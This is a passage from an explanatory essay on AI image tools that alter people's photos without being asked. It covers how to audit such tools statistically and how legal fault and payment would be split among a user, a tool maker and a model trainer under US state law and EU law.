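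Twitter decided that people should choose how to crop their pictures, and it began showing most photos in full. That summer it offered prizes to outsiders who could find other faults in its cropping software. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, used AI to make small changes to artificial faces and found that the software preferred faces that were slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Twitter's own researchers had compared people by race and gender, so their test would not have detected a preference for slim faces.

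Twitter had an easier decision than Adobe would have, because a photo site works well without automatic cropping. But Twitter tested something users had complained about, published unfavorable results and then changed the default. No image tool company appears to have done all three for unrequested alterations.

### What an adequate audit would look like

Suppose the design company tests its expand tool before the next conference season. As in the test suggested earlier, the testers would crop each photo at several heights and leave the text box empty. But they should also know what each person was wearing below the crop, so they could photograph men and women of different ages and skin tones in the same white shirts, at the same distance and in the same light. If the tool then gives women low necklines at the collar crop but doesn't do this to men, the testers can rule out the original clothes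 as the reason.

Any typed requests should be as ordinary as the ones real users make, such as "make this taller" or the background change suggested earlier for photos of people with scars. A request like "make her look professional" belongs in a separate test because people can disagree about what it means.

The testers should use the finished product, including its pre-ticked boxes, hidden instructions and checks, because these can change the result. OpenAI let its outside testers use DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and the developer API, and noted that differences in the safeguards could produce different results. Figures for the bare model from the company that trained it can't replace the design company's own test. If the tool offers three pictures for each edit, the testers should record how many pictures are bad and how many edits include at least one bad picture, since the second figure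 is closer to what a user experiences.

People should then judge the results without knowing what the test is for. They could see the original and the tool's picture in random order and mark which one is more revealing, or whether the skin or face has changed. Some pairs should be identical, to show how often raters report a change that isn't there. Automated judges are cheaper, but in the portrait study described earlier they flagged much more skin lightening than people did.

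A company also needs to set the pass mark before testing. If it sees a 0.4% failure rate the week before a launch, it can easily persuade itself that 0.5% was always acceptable. It might decide that visible underwear must appear in fewer than one picture in 1,000, but allow a higher rate for a neckline that is a little too low. It also has to decide what happens if the tool fails, for example that portrait expansion stays off until someone fixes the problem.

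#### How many pictures are enough

Suppose the testers generate 3,000 pictures and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

If testers find no failures, they can say that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but not that it is zero. If they find one failure, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

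The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent, which they often aren't. If testers expand 300 photos ten times each, the ten versions of one photo tend to succeed or fail together. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between them, the 3,000 pictures provide about as much information as 1,070 independent ones, and the limit is closer to 0.3%. Testers therefore learn more by adding photos of new people than by expanding the same photos more times.

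Demanding a perfect score is also rather harsh. A tool that fails once in 5,000 pictures has one-fifth of the maximum allowed failure rate of 0.1%, but it would still produce at least one failure in 3,000 pictures about 45% of the time. A test of 10,000 pictures is fairer because the company could allow up to four failures and still conclude that the rate is below 0.1%. The same tool would then pass about 95% of the time.

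Comparing groups takes more pictures. Suppose the tool sexualises 0.5% of women's photos and 0.1% of men's. The usual formula for the number of pictures needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a difference this large, at 80%. With failure rates of 0.005 and 0.001, the formula gives about 2,900 pictures per group. The testers would then expect only about 15 failures among the women and three among the men. A common correction for such small counts raises the requirement to about 3,400 pictures per group.

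A design company can manage this much testing. If three people rate each of 6,000 pictures at ten seconds per rating, the work takes 50 hours. Testing seven racial groups against each other would take far more time, because there are 21 pairs to compare and the testers would need a stricter standard to avoid finding a difference by chance. A small company might reasonably leave that to the company that trained the model.

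The company would also have to repeat the test when the trainer updates the model, since the old result applies to a version that users no longer have. Even a tool that passes will sometimes fail. At a million edits a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 pictures of people wrongly altered each day. A company with that many users also needs a way for people like the speaker, who have never opened the tool, to report a picture.

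## How would fault be divided in a particular case?

Suppose a conference organiser uses an AI tool to expand a speaker's headshot for a poster, the tool adds a plunging neckline, and the conference publishes the result. The speaker sues the organiser, the company that designed the tool and the company that trained the image model, and she proves that the picture cost her $100,000. The law probably wouldn't let her recover that much for humiliation, but assume here that it does.

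The organiser ticked the expand box himself, saw the result at full size and approved it without asking her. The tool company hadn't tested its tool on headshots, though nobody had complained about it yet. The trainer advertised its model for portraits but had tested it only on hostile requests. The jury finds the organiser 50% at fault, the tool company 35% and the trainer 15%.

Dividing responsibility among the parties is called comparative fault. California's standard *Civil Jury Instructions* (Judicial Council of California, 2021) require jurors to assign each party a percentage of responsibility, with the percentages totaling 100. Jurors decide the amount of damages without considering those percentages.

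Jurors get little help in choosing the percentages. In Washington State, the Revised Code of Washington's *"Fault" defined* requires them to consider the nature of each party's conduct and how far it caused the damage. The organiser was merely careless, but he had the last and easiest chance to stop the poster, so 50% is defensible. A judge in British Columbia might find it too high. Under one court's list of factors there, quoted in Alexi's *factors for assessing relative degrees of fault*, whoever was negligent first is usually more at fault than someone whose negligence resulted from it. Both companies were careless before the organiser opened the tool.

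Another jury could easily choose 35, 45 and 20 per cent. Votruba (2020) found that people varied widely in how much responsibility they gave a defendant, partly because some tend to explain behaviour by a person's character and others by the situation.

### Who pays

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The events company that employs the organiser would normally have to pay his share. If the company has gone bankrupt and he has no money, the speaker loses $50,000.

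Under joint and several liability, the speaker can collect the whole $100,000 from any one defendant, though she can't collect it twice. A trainer that was 15% at fault could therefore have to pay all of it. The rule keeps the speaker, who did nothing wrong, from bearing the loss when a defendant is bankrupt, though it seems harsh on the trainer.

A defendant that has paid too much can then seek contribution, which means recovering part of the money from the others. If the trainer paid the full $100,000, it could ask for $50,000 from the organiser and $35,000 from the tool company. Florida's contribution statute, as printed in FindLaw's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act*, limits the claim to the amount a defendant paid above its share. But shares don't always follow fault. Under the model law reproduced in Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)*, which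 many states adopted at least in part, three defendants split the damages equally. The trainer would pay $33,333, more than twice the $15,000 it would owe based on its 15% of the fault.

California combines the two kinds of liability. Under Civil Code section 1431.2, which voters enacted through Proposition 51 in 1986, defendants in personal injury cases are only severally liable for non-economic losses such as emotional distress, injury to reputation and humiliation. They are still jointly liable for economic losses such as lost wages. This is bad for the speaker, because most of what she suffered is likely to be humiliation.

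Suppose $20,000 of her loss is missed work and $80,000 is humiliation. The table shows what each defendant pays after contribution, assuming she sued everyone for negligence and the remaining defendants divide any missing joint share in proportion to their fault.

| Rule | Who can't pay | Organiser pays | Tool company pays | Trainer pays | Speaker receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | Nobody | $50,000 | $35,000 | $15,000 | $100,000 |
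| Several | Organiser | $0 | $35,000 | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| Several | Tool company | $50,000 | $0 | $15,000 | $65,000 |
| Joint and several | Organiser | $0 | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several | Tool company | $76,923 | $0 | $23,077 | $100,000 |
| California's mixture | Organiser | $0 | $42,000 | $18,000 | $60,000 |
| California's mixture | Tool company | $55,385 | $0 | $16,615 | $72,000 |

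As long as every defendant can pay, the speaker gets the same amount under every rule, so only the defendants have a reason to argue about percentages of fault.

She may do better in California with a product liability claim. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* (2017), strictly liable companies in one product's chain of distribution can't reduce what they owe the injured person by blaming each other. If the court counted the model as part of the tool, each company would be liable for all of their combined half of the humiliation damages, or $40,000. Even with the tool company bankrupt, she could collect the full $100,000 from the trainer and the organiser, $28,000 more than in the last row of the table.

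Minnesota Statutes' *Apportionment of Damages* generally makes a careless defendant liable for the whole award only if its share of the fault is greater than 50%. At exactly 50%, the organiser owes $50,000, but at 51% he could have to pay $100,000. That one-point difference matters because people vary a lot in how they divide blame.

In a real case, a Minnesota jury awarded $224,200 for a woman's injuries and put half of the fault on the Diocese of St. Cloud and half on her husband, whom she hadn't sued, according to Justia's *Staab v. Diocese of St. Cloud*. A lower court ordered the diocese to pay the full amount because the husband's half was uncollectible, but the state's Supreme Court disagreed. Under the general rule on uncollectible shares, a severally liable party can't be made to pay more than its own share, according to Foley Mansfield's *Minnesota Supreme Court Confirms Reallocation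 of Damages*. Minnesota has a separate rule for products, which makes others in the chain of manufacture and distribution cover a share that one of them can't pay. The trainer might therefore have to cover a bankrupt tool company's share, but not a bankrupt organiser's.

California juries can also assign fault to someone who isn't in the lawsuit, if a defendant proves that person's fault. The speaker has good reason to sue all three parties, because she may never collect any share assigned to someone she left out.

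### Changing one fact at a time

If the tool had saved the poster straight to a file without showing a preview, the organiser would have had less chance to notice the neckline, so part of his share of the fault would move to the tool company. He would still bear some of the fault because he could have opened the file before printing it. The trainer's share would hardly change, since its model would have behaved the same way.

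If the expand feature had been on by default, fault would again shift from the organiser to the tool company, because he only wanted to resize a picture and the company chose to have the tool invent part of it. This shift should be smaller than the one for a missing preview, because he still saw the neckline at full size, and after that it hardly mattered who had turned the feature on.

Earlier complaints about the same problem would raise the tool company's share. A dozen reports of lowered necklines, for example, would show that the company knew about the danger and carried on. Complaints about a different flaw, such as blurry hands, would prove very little. The British Columbia list treats indifference to the results of one's conduct as a reason for more blame. The organiser's percentage would fall, even though he was just as careless, because the shares must add up to 100. If the tool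 company had forwarded the complaints to the trainer, the trainer's share would probably rise too.

The trainer's share would rise most if it had measured the problem and told no one. If its own tests had found low necklines in 8% of tightly cropped headshots, it would have known more than either of the others, and a jury could reasonably give it the largest share. The tool company's share would fall, but not to zero, because it could have run a similar test itself. If the trainer had passed on the 8% figure and the tool company had released the tool anyway, fault would shift towards the tool company.

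If the organiser were instead a newsroom that required a second editor to compare every altered photo with the original, and nobody did so, the newsroom's share would rise above 50%, because a deliberate departure from a safety rule is another aggravating factor on the British Columbia list. This would not punish the newsroom merely for having a rule, since checking pictures is part of its job and it would also be at fault without one. If the second editor compared the photos but missed a subtle change, the newsroom's share should be lower than if nobody had looked.

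The organiser could owe much more if he had noticed the neckline and kept it to sell tickets. In California, someone who commits an intentional wrong can't use Proposition 51 to reduce what he owes for humiliation by pointing to other people's negligence. If the court treated the publication as an intentional wrong, he could owe the speaker all $80,000 for her humiliation, even if the companies' negligence had contributed to it.

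### When the user is also the person in the picture

Suppose instead that the speaker expanded her own headshot and put it on her professional profile without checking it properly. The jury assigns her the 50% of the fault that the organiser had, and the companies' shares stay the same. In California she would recover $50,000. The companies would have to prove that she was negligent and that her negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026).

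In Minnesota she might get nothing. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Comparative Fault; Effect* (2015), people can recover only if their fault isn't greater than that of "the person against whom recovery is sought". Her 50% is greater than either the tool company's 35% or the trainer's 15%. If the jury had put 30% on her, 50% on the tool company and 20% on the trainer, she could recover from the tool company but not the trainer.

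She has less excuse than the organiser for missing some alterations, because she knows what she was wearing and whether she has a scar. A jury might blame her for overlooking a change that a stranger would never notice. But if an app altered her selfie without asking, as Tinder's did, she was not careless before she had a fair chance to see the result.

The companies might also make the weak argument that the speaker was at fault for choosing a photo that ended at the collar. In cases about negligent services, such as medical treatment, California courts have declined to count the plaintiff's carelessness when it only created the need for the service. A doctor who botches an operation on a broken leg doesn't owe less in damages because the patient broke it by driving badly. Similarly, the speaker's photo was too short, and she used the tool to fix that. A court might not extend the rule from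 services to software, but it would still need a reason to find that choosing a normal headshot was negligent.

The same reasoning helps her in the original case, where she only supplied the photo. Conferences ask speakers for headshots, and she had no reason to expect that the neckline in hers would be changed.

### The same case in the European Union

The European Union's Product Liability Directive treats the injured person better once she has a valid claim. Suppose she loses €100,000, all from a diagnosed psychological illness that the Directive covers. The Directive applies only if the tool reached the market after 8 December 2026, the date set by a correction published in May.

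If the defect lies in the model, the tool company and the trainer are jointly and severally liable for the full €100,000, however careless the organiser was. He didn't make or supply the tool, so any claim against him would have to rest on other national law.

If the tool company paid everything and a national court followed the 50/35/15 split, the company could recover €15,000 from the trainer and €50,000 from the organiser's employer. If the employer was bankrupt, the two technology companies would bear its share. If both technology companies were bankrupt, the speaker might get nothing under the Directive, although the European Union allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases.

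The Directive treats her own fault differently from the organiser's. If she made the poster herself, a court may reduce what the companies owe her or refuse compensation altogether. The Directive sets no percentage of fault at which this happens. The court may also count the fault of anyone she is responsible for, so she might receive less if her assistant expanded the photo and posted it without checking it.

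### California's ban on blaming the AI

None of the three defendants can argue as a defense in a California court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, now Civil Code section 1714.46, bars that defense for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition narrow.

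California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously probably changes few results. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) reports no known case in which a defendant succeeded with this defence. Its example of an attempt is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a tribunal rejected this and ordered it to pay him $812.02. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) also already instructs juries that a negligent defendant can't avoid responsibility just because something else contributed to the harm.

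Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might read the bill as barring all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to make clear that defendants can still present such evidence if it concerns causation, foreseeability or another party's fault.

Each defendant in the speaker's case still has plenty to argue. The trainer could show that the neckline appears only with the tool company's hidden instructions. The tool company could show that it tested 10,000 headshots, found no low necklines and therefore couldn't have foreseen this one. The organiser could say that he had no reason to expect a resizing tool to change anyone's clothes. But if they admit that the tool drew the neckline, they can't argue that they owe nothing because no human chose it.

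California's jury instructions let jurors assign fault only to people and businesses, and the law doesn't determine which of them receives the blame that jurors would have liked to give the AI. In the mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some participants who had to reassign the AI's share gave part of it to the user or the victim. The speaker's lawyer should therefore explain to the jury why the companies are responsible for what their software did.

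### The evidence that decides the shares

Most of the arguments above depend on records, and the speaker usually holds very few of them.

| Evidence | Who probably has it | How it could move the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | Speaker or organiser | If a longer photo was available and the organiser knew, his share rises |
| Edit history | Tool company, or the organiser's computer | If he rejected two versions with a buttoned shirt, his share rises; if he saw no preview, it falls |
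| Version and settings | Tool company and trainer | If the expand box was ticked in advance, the tool company's share rises |
| Provenance data | Anyone with an intact copy of the picture | It may identify the tool, so that its maker can receive a share at all |
| Complaint logs | Tool company and trainer | Earlier reports of the same fault raise the share of whoever received them |
| Audit results | Whoever ran the tests | A known but undisclosed failure rate raises that company's share; a careful test lowers it |

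Provenance data is information attached to a file about its origin and edits. Some AI tools add a signed record naming the software. Such a record could have helped Elizabeth Laraki, who never publicly identified the tool that altered her photo. But websites often strip this data from uploaded pictures, and a screenshot or printed poster won't contain it. Even an intact record may show only that someone used generative AI and leave out the versions the organiser rejected.

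The version and settings also make it possible to rerun the edit and trace the technical cause. The speaker should ask all three defendants to preserve their records as soon as she sees the poster, before the companies delete old logs or replace the model.

In the EU, a court can order a company to present its evidence in an easily understood form, if the effort is proportionate. That could save the speaker from interpreting thousands of lines of raw logs. The companies can also ask her for evidence, such as the original photo and her medical records. Michot and Kristensen advise companies to keep thorough records of design, development, testing, performance monitoring and corrective action.

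Good records can also protect a company. In California, a defendant that wants to shift some of the fault to another party generally has to prove that the other party was at fault. A tool company that has deleted the edit history will find it harder to show that the organiser saw the neckline before he approved the poster.
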